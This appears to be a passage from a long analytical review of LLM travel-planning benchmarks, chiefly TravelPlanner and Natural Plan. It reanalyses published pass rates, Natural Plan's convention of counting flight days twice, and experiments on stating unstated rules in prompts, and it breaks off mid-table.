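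Because of the scoring precondition, the hard pass rates in the table count as failures both plans that break the budget and plans whose budget is never checked because they are incomplete or use invented items.

A rough way to separate them is to estimate what share of plans qualified. If completeness and sandbox use are independent, that share is the product of their pass rates, and

$$\text{pass rate among qualifying plans} \approx \frac{\text{published pass rate}}{\text{Within Sandbox rate} \times \text{Complete Information rate}}$$

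For easy requests in two-stage mode, about 20% of plans qualified (0.374 × 0.534) and 10.1% passed the budget check, so roughly half of the qualifying plans were within budget. The share was also roughly half in sole-planning mode, where about 72% qualified and 37.4% passed the budget check. The table gives the same calculation for all budget rates and for the other constraints on hard requests.

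| Constraint and level | Two-stage, published | Two-stage, adjusted | Sole-planning, published | Sole-planning, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, easy | 10.1 | 51 | 37.4 | 52 |
| Budget, medium | 8.4 | 51 | 35.1 | 51 |
| Budget, hard | 4.4 | 22 | 25.1 | 33 |
| Room Rule, hard | 11.3 | 57 | 43.6 | 57 |
| Room Type, hard | 13.8 | 70 | 56.7 | 74 |
| Cuisine, hard | 11.4 | 58 | 46.7 | 61 |
| Transportation, hard | 18.6 | 95 | 77.5 | 102 |

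The published figures suggest that GPT-4-Turbo became about four to six times worse at keeping to a budget when it had to gather its own information. After adjustment, it may have become hardly any worse on easy and medium requests, where most of the apparent fall could come from plans that were incomplete or contained invented items. On hard requests, some of the fall remains. The other constraints on medium requests, which the table leaves out, follow this pattern less closely. Cuisine, for example, comes to 65% in two-stage mode and 83% in sole-planning mode.

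The weak point is the assumption that the two checks are independent. It can't be exactly right, because it gives an impossible 102% for Transportation. The assumption matters little in sole-planning mode, where almost all plans were complete. However the two checks are related, between 71% and 76% of easy plans must have qualified, so the adjusted budget rate is between 49% and 53%.

Whether the two checks are independent matters a great deal in two-stage mode. The share of easy plans that qualified for the budget check must lie between 10.1%, the share that passed it, and 37.4%, the Within Sandbox rate, so the adjusted budget rate could be anything from 27% to 100%. The checks are known to be partly dependent, because the agent delivered no plan for 7% of requests and a missing plan fails both. Allowing for this lowers the adjusted rates for easy and medium requests from 51% to about 47%.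 If a failed search also tends to cause both errors in the same plan, the real rates are even lower. The agreement between the two modes is suggestive but not strong evidence.

The same adjustment narrows the micro gap. Among qualifying plans, the hard micro pass rate is about 56% in two-stage mode and 60% in sole-planning mode. The fairest comparison is with the six commonsense checks outside the precondition, which GPT-4-Turbo passed 70% and 79% of the time, respectively. The gap then shrinks from 53 points to about 14 in two-stage mode, and from 36 to about 19 in sole-planning mode. By these estimates, the precondition accounts for nearly three quarters of the micro gap in two-stage mode and about half in sole-planning mode.

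### From two macro rates to a final pass rate

The final pass rate can't be worked out from the two macro pass rates alone, but they do set limits on it. Let $a$ be the commonsense macro pass rate, $b$ the hard macro pass rate and $f$ the final pass rate, all as fractions. A plan that passes everything belongs to both groups, so $f$ can't be larger than the smaller of $a$ and $b$. For the lower limit, a share $1-a$ of plans fails on commonsense and a share $1-b$ fails on hard constraints. If no plan fails on both, these add up to $2-a-b$, and no more than that share can fail overall. The remaining plans, at least $a+b-1$, must pass everything. A share can't be negative, so

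$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le f \le \min(a,b)$$

For GPT-4-Turbo in sole-planning mode, the final pass rate could fall anywhere from 0% to 15.2%. If plans passed the two kinds of constraint independently, the expected rate would be 0.152 × 0.231, or 3.5%. The published rate is 4.4%, or 44 plans out of 1,000 instead of 35.

Any plan that passes all eight commonsense checks automatically qualifies for the hard ones. This precondition links the two pass rates, so a link between them does not by itself show that a model that attends to unstated rules also attends to stated ones. On the estimate above, about 72% of all plans qualified, so the hard macro pass rate among qualifying plans was about 32%. Applying that rate to the 15.2% of plans with no commonsense failure gives an expected final rate of 4.8%, close to the published 4.4%. In two-stage mode, assuming simple independence gives an expected final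 rate of 0.1%, while allowing for the precondition gives 0.6%, the same as the published figure. The exact match is partly luck, because the published figure represents only six plans, four of them for easy requests.

Once the precondition is taken into account, GPT-4-Turbo's success on stated requirements seems largely unrelated to its success on unstated ones. If satisfying the user's requests usually meant breaking an unstated rule, the final rate should have been clearly lower than expected. There is no sign of that in these totals, although conflicts between particular rules, such as the budget and the ban on repeated restaurants, could exist without showing up in them.

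### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often report an unaided model's score as a baseline for their own system, though they differ in which rates they report. None of the four discussed here tests a 2026 flagship model on its own, so their baselines probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

GPT-5-Chat's scores are the most likely to mislead. *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.7% on the full test set when the model answers directly, 39.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 39.1% with ReAct. The results table is captioned Pass@1, which normally means the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. But according to the appendix, the TravelPlanner score is the average of five rates: the delivery rate (the share of requests that receive any plan) and the micro and macro pass rates for commonsense and hard constraints. The paper doesn't report the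 five rates separately, and the average doesn't include the final pass rate.

By the same formula, GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 test results average 52.6% in sole-planning mode and 34.9% in two-stage mode. Greedy search averages 51.2%, even though it never produced a fully acceptable plan. GPT-5-Chat could therefore have scored 39% without solving a single request. Its score also doesn't show that it was worse than GPT-4-Turbo, because Cheng and colleagues don't specify which mode they used.

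*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports separate rates for GPT-4o working as a single agent, but omits the hard micro pass rate. This baseline has commonsense pass rates of 88.9% (micro) and 35% (macro), and a hard macro pass rate of 50%. Its final pass rate is 25% in one table and 20% in another, although the other rates that appear in both tables are identical. A third table lists a TravelPlanner baseline with a final pass rate of 10%. All three final rates are possible under the limits above, but they seem to describe the same baseline, so none is a safe basis for comparison.

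Two other papers report all four pass rates and the final one. In *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025) ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in TravelPlanner's original single-agent setup, in which the agent gathers its own information. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of 80 requests. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-flash-lite with three general strategies: ReAct, Reflexion and Plan-and-Solve, which plans its actions before carrying them out. They don't specify the mode or the set of requests, but the macro and final rates of these three baselines all correspond to whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of the validation set.

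| Source | Model and strategy | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68.6 | 3.8 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Ou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, ReAct | 78.6 | 16.1 | 83.8 | 61.7 | 7.2 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Reflexion | 80.5 | 26.7 | 77.9 | 55.6 | 12.8 |
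| Jeong and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Plan-and-Solve | 84.7 | 26.1 | 78.9 | 56.7 | 13.3 |

GPT-4o's results look much like GPT-4-Turbo's in two-stage mode. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, with six plans that passed every constraint. Unlike GPT-4-Turbo, it had a higher macro pass rate on commonsense constraints than on hard constraints, though only by 14 plans to 11. Its commonsense micro pass rate was almost the same as GPT-4o's, yet 14 of its plans had no commonsense failures, compared with only three of GPT-4o's. Claude's failures must have been concentrated in fewer plans, which the micro rate doesn't show.

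Jeong and colleagues' results are best compared with GPT-4-Turbo's on the validation set, because validation and test scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the planner. *HiMAP-Travel*, for example, reports hard micro pass rates about 25 points lower on the test set, but slightly higher hard macro rates. It attributes the drop to a different mix of requests. This is doubtful because both sets contain nearly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard requests, and GPT-4-Turbo's hard micro rate differed by only 3 points between them.

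On the validation set, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.4% of commonsense checks and 47.1% of hard-constraint checks (micro) in sole-planning mode. Two years later, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite passed about the same share of commonsense checks (79% to 85%) but a far higher share of hard ones (78% to 84%). If the comparison is sound, nearly all the improvement was on the requirements that users state. With ReAct, the gap reversed, and the micro pass rate was 5 points higher on hard constraints than on commonsense ones.

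These baselines may have had some outside help. Jeong and colleagues say that their TravelPlanner environment removes options that would break the budget or another constraint before the planner sees them. The baselines probably chose from the full list, because the paper describes this filter as part of its own system's setup and reports that 20–30% of feasible tasks went over budget when the baseline strategies wrote a plan in one pass. If the baselines did choose from the filtered list, their hard pass rates are too high.

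With ReAct, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's published macro pass rates were 61.7% on hard constraints and 16.1% on commonsense ones. The difference in the number of checks would produce about the same gap by itself. On the validation set, a planner with an 80% chance of passing each check, stated or unstated, would have expected macro pass rates of 61.7% and 16.8%, respectively. This calculation ignores the precondition and assumes that the checks are independent, so it doesn't prove that the model was equally good at both kinds of constraint. But a macro gap of this size is no evidence that the model was worse at unstated rules.

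The final pass rates in this set are slightly lower than they would be if the two macro rates were independent. Independence would give about 18 fully successful plans for ReAct, 27 for Reflexion and 27 for Plan-and-Solve, but the actual numbers are 13, 23 and 24. The precondition should have pushed them above the predicted numbers, as it apparently did for GPT-4-Turbo. The shortfalls are small enough to be chance, especially since all three strategies used the same model and probably the same requests. But they are also what we would expect if a model that usually gives users what they ask for sometimes broke an unstated rule in doing so.

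## Natural Plan: stated limits and an unstated way of counting days

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) designed another benchmark, *NATURAL PLAN*, to state every limit on a plan in the request. They score each plan as right or wrong and report no separate commonsense score, so the benchmark can't show the kind of gap that TravelPlanner does. But one of its three tasks depends on a way of counting days that the request never explains, and some recent models that count differently score close to zero.

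### The three tasks and the exact match

Trip planning has 1,600 test items. In each, a traveller wants to visit three to ten European cities, staying two to seven days in each city, and will take only direct flights. The request gives the total length of the trip, the pairs of cities with direct flights, and some fixed dates, such as a conference. The model has to find an order of cities that meets these constraints.

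The other two tasks have 1,000 items each. In meeting planning, a visitor to San Francisco tries to see as many friends as possible in a day, given the travel times and the hours when each friend is free. In calendar scheduling, the model looks for a half-hour or hour when everyone is free, either for two to seven people on one day or for two people over up to five days.

Zheng and colleagues looked up the flight connections and driving times and put them in the prompt, so the model never has to search. The setting resembles TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode, though without prices, hotels or restaurants. The standard prompt also contains five worked examples.

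A program then extracts the details of the model's plan and compares them with a single reference answer. For a trip, these details are the day of each flight and the two cities it connects. A plan fails if any detail is wrong, so the score is as strict as TravelPlanner's final pass rate.

Exact-match scoring is fair only if each request has one right answer. Zheng and colleagues say they added enough constraints to ensure this for trips and calendars. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) lists unique answers as one of the two main differences between the trip task and TravelPlanner. But *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reports numerous itineraries that met every constraint yet differed from the reference, for example by visiting the cities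 in another feasible order. The paper doesn't give a count, so it's hard to tell how much this lowers the scores.

### Are the constraints hidden?

*PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), says that Natural Plan's tasks "often have hidden constraints". Its only example is calendar scheduling, where the model must account for each person's availability. But this constraint isn't hidden, because the request lists everyone's busy periods, though combining them can be difficult.

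The calendar task does have unstated rules, however. In one item that Zheng and colleagues print, Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on Monday. Harold is free all day, and Patrick has five busy periods. The request asks only for a time that works. Six slots that start on the hour or half-hour would work, but the reference answer is 9:30 to 10:00. A model that proposed noon would meet every stated requirement and still fail. The unstated rule is to choose the earliest slot that works. Other requests in the benchmark state this rule outright.

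The reference slot also begins exactly when one of Patrick's meetings ends, so the model must assume he needs no break. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents whose instructions cover both points. The agents may use a slot that touches a busy period, and if they have no candidate to check, they compute the earliest valid one.

### Sixteen days in a fortnight

The unstated convention in trip planning matters more because it affects every item. One printed request is for a 14-day trip with six days in Florence, five in Barcelona and five in Helsinki. The traveller wants to meet a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14. Barcelona has direct flights to and from both other cities, but there are none between Helsinki and Florence.

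The stays add up to 16 days but fit into 14 because a day with a flight counts as a day in both cities. The traveller spends days 1 to 5 in Helsinki, days 5 to 9 in Barcelona, and days 9 to 14 in Florence, so the two flight days, 5 and 9, each count twice.

The same arithmetic holds for any trip in the benchmark. If $T$ is the total number of days, $N$ the number of cities and $d_i$ the length of the stay in city $i$, there are $N-1$ flights between cities, and each adds one double-counted day:

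$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i = T + (N-1)$$

For the Florence trip, 6 + 5 + 5 = 14 + 2. A ten-city trip has nine shared days.

The convention is fairly natural, since someone who arrives in Barcelona on a Monday and leaves on Friday might well call the visit five days. The stays don't overlap when counted in nights. Four nights in Helsinki, four in Barcelona and five in Florence make 13, the normal number for a 14-day trip.

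The model has to infer this way of counting days from the five worked examples, where each new stay begins on the day the previous one ends. Neither the request nor the general instruction explains it. TravelPlanner's prompt, by contrast, explains how to record a day spent in two cities.

A careful reader could also work out the convention from the request alone, because 16 days of visits would not fit into 14 days if every day belonged to only one city. Some requests contain an even stronger clue. In an 18-day item printed by Zhang and colleagues, the traveller attends a show in Bucharest from day 6 to day 10 and a conference in Dublin from day 10 to day 14, and so must be in both cities on day 10.

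Zhang and colleagues print two attempts at this item by GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model. They cut off its reasoning after 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and asked for an itinerary. In one attempt, the model had added up the stays, found that they came to 23 days rather than 18, and suggested that some must overlap. Its itinerary met every constraint. In the other, it had treated day 10 as a conflict, and its itinerary met none. The pair illustrates how much can depend on noticing the overlap. But Zhang and colleagues chose such pairs for their contrast from 64 attempts per item, so this one doesn't show how often this happens.

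This counting convention determines what the user's numbers mean, whereas TravelPlanner's rule against repeated restaurants adds a requirement the user didn't give. The convention is closer to TravelPlanner's unexplained formula for the cost of a trip. A model that gets either one wrong appears to have ignored a stated limit.

### Rereading the printed errors

Zheng and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4o's failed trips and attributed seven to missing flight connections and three to travel dates. They concluded that the model had failed to understand and respect the constraints. They print one example of each kind of failure, and the same way of counting days appears in both.

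The date error comes from an eight-day trip with four days in Berlin, three in Munich and three in Dubrovnik. GPT-4o put the traveller in Berlin on days 1 to 4, Munich on days 4 to 7 and Dubrovnik on days 7 to 10, and labelled both later stays as three days. Each lasts four days by the benchmark's counting, but the labels are correct if a flight day counts only for the city the traveller leaves. Munich then gets days 5 to 7, and Dubrovnik gets days 8 to 10. On this reading, every city gets the requested time, but the plan is still wrong because it was introduced as an eight-day trip and ends on day 10.

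The flight error appears in GPT-4o's answer to the Florence request. The table compares that answer with the reference plan and with three plans from a separate experiment, in which models reviewed a proposed solution and corrected any errors they found.

| City | Requested stay | Reference | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5, revised | GPT-4, revised | Gemini 1.5 Pro, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 5 days | 1–5 | 5–10 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 14 |
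| Barcelona | 5 days | 5–9 | 1–5 | 5–10 | 5–9 | 1–5, 12–13 |
| Florence | 6 days | 9–14 | 10–14 | 10–15 | 10–14 | 6–11 |

GPT-4o sent the traveller from Helsinki to Florence, although there is no direct flight between them. It also described days 5 to 10 in Helsinki as five days, which again fits the rule that a flight day counts only for the city left behind. That delayed the start of the Florence stay to day 10, and GPT-4o described the remaining days as six, which is wrong by either method. An error that Zheng and colleagues classified under flights therefore also involved counting. Counting may have contributed to more than three of the ten failures, but we can't tell how many from one example.

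GPT-4o made these mistakes even after it was given five solutions that used shared days, so examples are evidently not always enough to make a model follow a convention.

### Why self-correction lowered the scores

Self-correction lowered every model's trip planning score, with larger drops for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for GPT-3.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may be overconfident when they correct their own work.

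Another possibility is that models spoil correct answers when they revise them, as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro probably did in the printed examples. GPT-4 objected that the proposed solution used 15 days (5, 5 and 6 actually add up to 16) when only 14 were available. It removed the overlaps by taking a day from Helsinki and another from Florence. Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to "overlapping days", giving day 5 as its example, and produced a plan that reaches Helsinki only on the last day. Both models were objecting to the convention itself, and the plans they described look like the reference. GPT-3.5 objected instead to the date of arrival in Florence, and its revised plan runs to day 15.

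The self-correction prompt may have encouraged such objections. The version Zheng and colleagues print contains the request and the proposed solution but none of the five worked examples. A model that had followed the examples the first time would have had to judge the same plan without them.

Three outputs for one request can't establish why the scores fell. They show that a model asked to look for errors can mistake the convention for an error, but not how often this happened or how many correct plans it made wrong. To test this, the experiment could be repeated with the worked examples included, or with one sentence explaining that flight days count twice. If the scores still fell, overconfidence would be a better explanation.

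Higher starting scores are enough to explain why stronger models lost more. GPT-3.5 initially solved only 7.3% of the trips, so it could lose at most 7.3 percentage points.

### Scores in 2024

In the original tests, GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trips and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%, but GPT-4o solved only 3.7%. The best scores on the other tasks were 47% in meeting planning, by GPT-4, and 48.9% in calendar scheduling, by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

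Every model scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. As with TravelPlanner's macro pass rates, part of the decline in scores on longer trips comes from the number of details that must all be right. A model that placed each flight correctly 72% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 52% of three-city trips, which have two flights, but 5% of ten-city trips, which have nine.

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved far more trips when it was given more worked examples. On a fifth of the test set, it solved 2.7% of trips with one example and 39.9% with 800. Most of the improvement must have come from the first few examples, since it solved 34.8% of the full set with five. The extra examples may have taught it the counting convention, the answer format that the scoring program needs to find the flights, or both.

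### Scores of newer models

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 50 problems from each task. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash are averages over three runs. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved without outside help.

| Model | Calendar scheduling | Meeting planning | Trip planning |
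|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 93.0 | 84.4 | 98.4 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2024, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the score varied by 12 points in meeting planning but by only 2 in trip planning. The judge's inconsistency therefore can't explain the 93-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash in trip planning.

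The counting convention probably explains the low trip scores. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the trip task by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count a travel day only for the city of departure, as GPT-4o did in its printed errors. They don't mention GPT-5.4 there, but its other results suggest that it does the same. It solved 85% of the meeting problems, which also require it to satisfy many constraints together. When La Malfa and colleagues had it describe the trips formally for a separate planning program, its score stayed low, at 3.3%. A planning program should help a model that struggles to search for a route, but it can't help if the model has described the days wrongly.

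La Malfa and colleagues blame the benchmark, calling its treatment of travel days ambiguous and, for long journeys, unrealistic. They are right that a score of 5% misleads readers who take it as a measure of planning ability. But the request favors one reading over the other, because counting each day only once makes every trip in the benchmark impossible. A human travel agent who noticed this would probably ask the customer what they meant. The models can't ask, but they could try the other reading. La Malfa and colleagues don't specify whether the models saw the five worked examples, so GPT-5.4 may have had only the arithmetic as a clue.

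The way days are counted is unlikely to be the only difficulty. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 problems from each task. They accepted any plan that satisfied all the constraints, and their sample of the answer format includes a shared day, with Reykjavik on days 1 to 2 and Stockholm on days 2 to 4. Trip planning was still harder than the other two tasks, and the models' success in both trip and meeting planning fell quickly as constraints were added.

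Zhang and colleagues report much higher figures for some models, such as 81.5% for Grok-3-mini on trips, but these measure the share of constraints satisfied, like TravelPlanner's micro pass rates. A model could score 81.5% with very few fully correct plans.

La Malfa and colleagues describe Natural Plan as already saturated by the base models, meaning that the scores are too high to distinguish them. This is roughly true of strong models on meeting planning and calendar scheduling. In meeting planning, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash are about level, with scores close to the 83.8% that *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* reports for an evolutionary search. In calendar scheduling, some of the remaining failures may be valid answers, since La Malfa and colleagues also found requests with several solutions in that task. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) still draws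 100 problems from each of these two tasks to test how well models translate requests into programs, but leaves out trip planning.

Models' scores on the trip task still differ widely, though probably more because of how they count days than how well they plan. Adding one sentence about flight days to the prompt and rerunning GPT-5.4 would show how much of its 93-point deficit comes from the day-counting convention.

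## Experiments on why models break rules they were not told

The simplest test of whether a model breaks a rule because it was not told about it is to state the rule and run the model again. Miin and Wei (2024), in *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning*, ran this test with GPT-4-Turbo on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, in sole-planning mode. They identified the constraints that the model handled worst and wrote them into the prompt. The final pass rate rose from 5.6% to 12.8%, but nearly three quarters of the plans still broke at least one commonsense rule.

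### Writing the rules into the prompt

Miin and Wei don't list the constraints they added. These probably included the budget and Minimum Nights Stay, which had some of GPT-4-Turbo's lowest pass rates in the original tests. Miin and Wei also tried prompts containing a summary, written by another model, GPT-4o, of the rules in TravelPlanner's scoring program. The table gives the results in percent.

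| Prompt for GPT-4-Turbo | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1 | 17.8 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 5.6 |
| Worst constraints added by hand | 84.9 | 27.2 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o's summary of the rules | 81.4 | 15.6 | 37.1 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o's summary plus one example plan | 81.4 | 18.3 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 6.7 |

With the constraints added by hand, failed commonsense checks fell from 287 to 217 (24%). Failed checks on hard constraints, which the request already stated, fell from 209 to 163 (22%). If the model had broken the commonsense rules mainly because nobody had mentioned them, commonsense failures should have fallen much further than hard-constraint failures. The comparison isn't exact, because the added constraints may have included hard ones, and because a plan with invented hotels isn't eligible for hard-constraint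 credit, so fixing the hotels can also reduce hard-constraint failures.

If Miin and Wei's prompt stated the Minimum Nights Stay rule, GPT-4-Turbo probably still broke it sometimes, so the remaining failures may not all concern rules left out of the prompt. The model broke this rule in about two thirds of its plans in the original tests, which would be about 120 failures in 180 plans. If it had always obeyed the rule once told, commonsense failures should have fallen by about 120, not 70, unless it got worse at something else.

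They also changed the format of the travel data from JSON (a nested text format) to plain tables. In a follow-up paper, they credit the new format with notable improvements, so stating the rules may have helped less than the table suggests. The result for GPT-4o's summary also suggests this. Although the summary was based on the complete scoring program and used with the new format, only five plans passed everything, compared with ten under the original prompt. However, this version also left out the sample itinerary, which may have reduced the number of passes.

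The follow-up paper, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Dynamic Constraints through Human-in-the-Loop Discriminators* (Wei, Miin and Miin, 2024), tested whether people or a model are better at choosing an example plan to add to GPT-4o's summary. The human method ranked ten plans by difficulty, adding up points for things like extra days, cities and travellers. The final pass rate was 7.8% with the top-ranked plan and 6.1% with GPT-4o-mini's choice. Wei and colleagues describe the higher figure as a 40% improvement on the original prompt, but it means 14 successful plans instead of 10. Most of the other rates fell sharply. With GPT-4o-mini's choice, the hard micro pass rate was 14.3%, compared with 54.8% for the example plan in the earlier paper. The choice of a single example may therefore matter more than whether the prompt states the rules, and the study provides little evidence about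 which rules the model would apply unprompted.

*Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* includes a cleaner comparison, in which models received a list of reminders along with the request. In one version, people wrote the list, which told the model not to repeat restaurants or attractions, not to combine self-driving with flights, and to follow minimum-stay requirements. In other versions, the model wrote its own list after studying failed plans. The paper doesn't specify which version produced its main results. Those results leave out the two smallest models, which were excluded only from the versions with model-written reminders, and this suggests that the results come from one of those versions. The sample itinerary in the prompt repeats no restaurant, so the flaw in TravelPlanner's original sample can't explain the failures.

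| GPT-4o on the validation set | Commonsense macro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 31.1 | 31.1 | 7.8 |
| With reminders | 41.7 | 27.2 | 8.3 |
| Trained on 45 human-made plans | 68.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

With reminders, 19 more of GPT-4o's plans passed every commonsense check, but seven fewer passed every hard check, and only one more passed all the checks. Without them, GPT-4o evidently wasn't applying some of the unstated rules as well as it could. The reminders may also have made it attend less to the user's own requirements, although this didn't happen with the other three models. Averaged over all four models, the commonsense macro rate rose by 4.4 points and the hard macro rate by 2.3.

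Training on a few dozen examples had a much larger effect on the commonsense rate than reminders did, which suggests that GPT-4o can satisfy eight commonsense rules in one plan. Many of its commonsense failures therefore seem to have come from habit. The paper's explanation is that these rules are the same for every trip, so a model can learn them as fixed patterns, whereas the hard constraints change with each request.

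All these results are from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a 2026 flagship model. Some newer prompts include the rules. For example, the planner prompt in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) includes an instruction to choose either flights or self-driving and "stick to it". The nearest recent evidence is from other planning tasks, in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* by Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025). They added one-sentence constraints to the problems in four datasets, and the performance of four reasoning models consistently halved, so stating a rule in plain words didn't guarantee that these models could plan with it.

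### Finding a constraint and applying it

A model might also fail because it never picks the constraint out of the request. Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested this step separately in *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents* by giving two models TravelPlanner's requests and asking only for the constraints. GPT-4o was right 99.89% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 99.78%. Both failed on a request that confusingly asked for rooms that were not shared and also private.

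In the next test, the models had to apply two of those constraints, room type and house rules. They received the accommodation listings for every city the trip might include and had to select all the places that met the user's requirements on both. They could ignore the price and the minimum stay. In one version, they had only the request in ordinary language. In the other, Zhang and colleagues also gave them the correct constraints. The table gives percentages, with the first two columns pooled over all requests.

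| Model | Constraints supplied | Suitable places that the model found | Selected places that were suitable | Requests with a perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 24 | 73 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 30 | 76 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | No | 29 | 65 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Yes | 55 | 76 | 24 |

Even when given the correct constraints, both models chose an unsuitable place about a quarter of the time. They didn't have to write an itinerary or stay within a budget, so conflicts between rules can't explain these errors. The models had trouble checking a long list against two conditions. In one respect, the test is harder than planning, because it requires a complete list of suitable flats, while a traveller needs only one in each city.

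DeepSeek found almost twice as many suitable places when it was given constraints that it could already extract almost perfectly. Experiments that disclose a rule to a model are therefore harder to interpret, because an improvement doesn't prove that the model had not learned the rule. The prompt may only have helped the model apply it when choosing.

Zhang and colleagues tested only requirements the user had stated. A matching test for unstated rules would have a model list what any sensible itinerary should avoid, then check whether its plans avoid those things. For the remaining ability, reasoning under constraints, Zhang and colleagues collected final pass rates from earlier work, including 4.4% for GPT-4-Turbo and 10.0% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These rates combine every kind of failure, so they don't isolate reasoning. They also vary between papers, and *Revealing the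 Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* gives 15.6% for o1.

### Which parts of the prompt affect the plan

*Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* also measures how strongly each part of the prompt influences what the model writes. The method is to blank out one part and see how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same plan. If $X$ is the full prompt, $\hat{X}_i$ is the prompt with part $i$ blanked out, and $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the plan, the attribution score is

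$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_j \mid \hat{X}_i, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

A score near zero means the model would probably have written the same thing without that part of the prompt. The researchers measured the influence of the question by blanking out the traveller's request, and the influence of the constraints by blanking out the attributes of the items the model had chosen, such as the price of a flat. If the model chose the flat because it was cheap, hiding the price should make that choice much less likely.

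The constraints scored below 25 for every model tested, on a scale where 100 means a dominant influence. In TravelPlanner, cuisine was the only attribute that contributed much to the plans of Llama3.1-70B, an open-weight model. The influence of the traveller's request also declined from the first days of the plan to the last.

If these scores are right, models often choose a room with little regard for its price or minimum stay, so they would break the minimum-stay rule whether or not the prompt mentioned it. The scores can't explain repeated restaurants, because no field in the data marks a restaurant as already visited.

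The method may understate the influence of the constraints. The formula keeps the earlier part of the plan in place, and after the first few words of a listing's name, the model can complete the rest by copying, whatever the price. If the score averages over the whole name, it will be low even when the choice depended on the price. The question's influence may decline because, by day five, the model can infer much of what it needs from the four days already written, rather than because it has forgotten the question. The measurements also cover only open-weight models from 2024, because OpenAI's interface didn't give the researchers enough control over the output.

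A simpler test in the same paper gives clearer evidence that stating the rules can matter. When the researchers removed the constraint descriptions from Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, Llama3.1-70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%. Blocksworld's rules are partly arbitrary, so a model can't be expected to guess them all, whereas it is much easier to guess that a traveller wants to sleep somewhere and get home.

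### Shorter data, worked examples and feedback

Some failures on unstated rules come from the length of the prompt. Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already an older model, in sole-planning mode. The travel data average about 10,000 tokens per request. The researchers shortened them by about 60% by removing options that broke the user's requirements, such as restaurants with the wrong cuisine, and details such as phone numbers.

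The hard micro pass rate on the validation set rose from 11.0% to 29.0%, which is unsurprising because the filter had removed many of the wrong answers. The commonsense micro rate also rose, from 60.2% to 74.4%, and the commonsense macro rate rose from 4.4% to 18.9%, even though the filter used only the user's stated requirements. The share of plans with invented items fell by 16 percentage points. This drop accounts for only about 0.16 of the 1.14 extra commonsense checks that an average plan passed, so most of the improvement was on other rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo had therefore broken many of the unstated rules for reasons other than not being told them.

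Worked examples also helped, but two helped more than five. Each came from the human-made training plans, so it illustrated every unstated rule without stating any. With the shortened data, the commonsense macro rate was 18.9% with no examples, 32.2% with two and 26.3% with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that more examples distract the model, and the share of plans with invented items did rise from 39% with two examples to 50% with five.

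The feedback experiment tests whether models that have been told the rules notice when a plan breaks them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo revise GPT-3.5-Turbo's plans over four rounds, using feedback on only the commonsense rules. The feedback came from the benchmark's coded rules, a language model or a random generator. Both language models received descriptions of all eight rules and two examples of their use. The table gives the commonsense macro pass rate.

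| Source of feedback | Before revision | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
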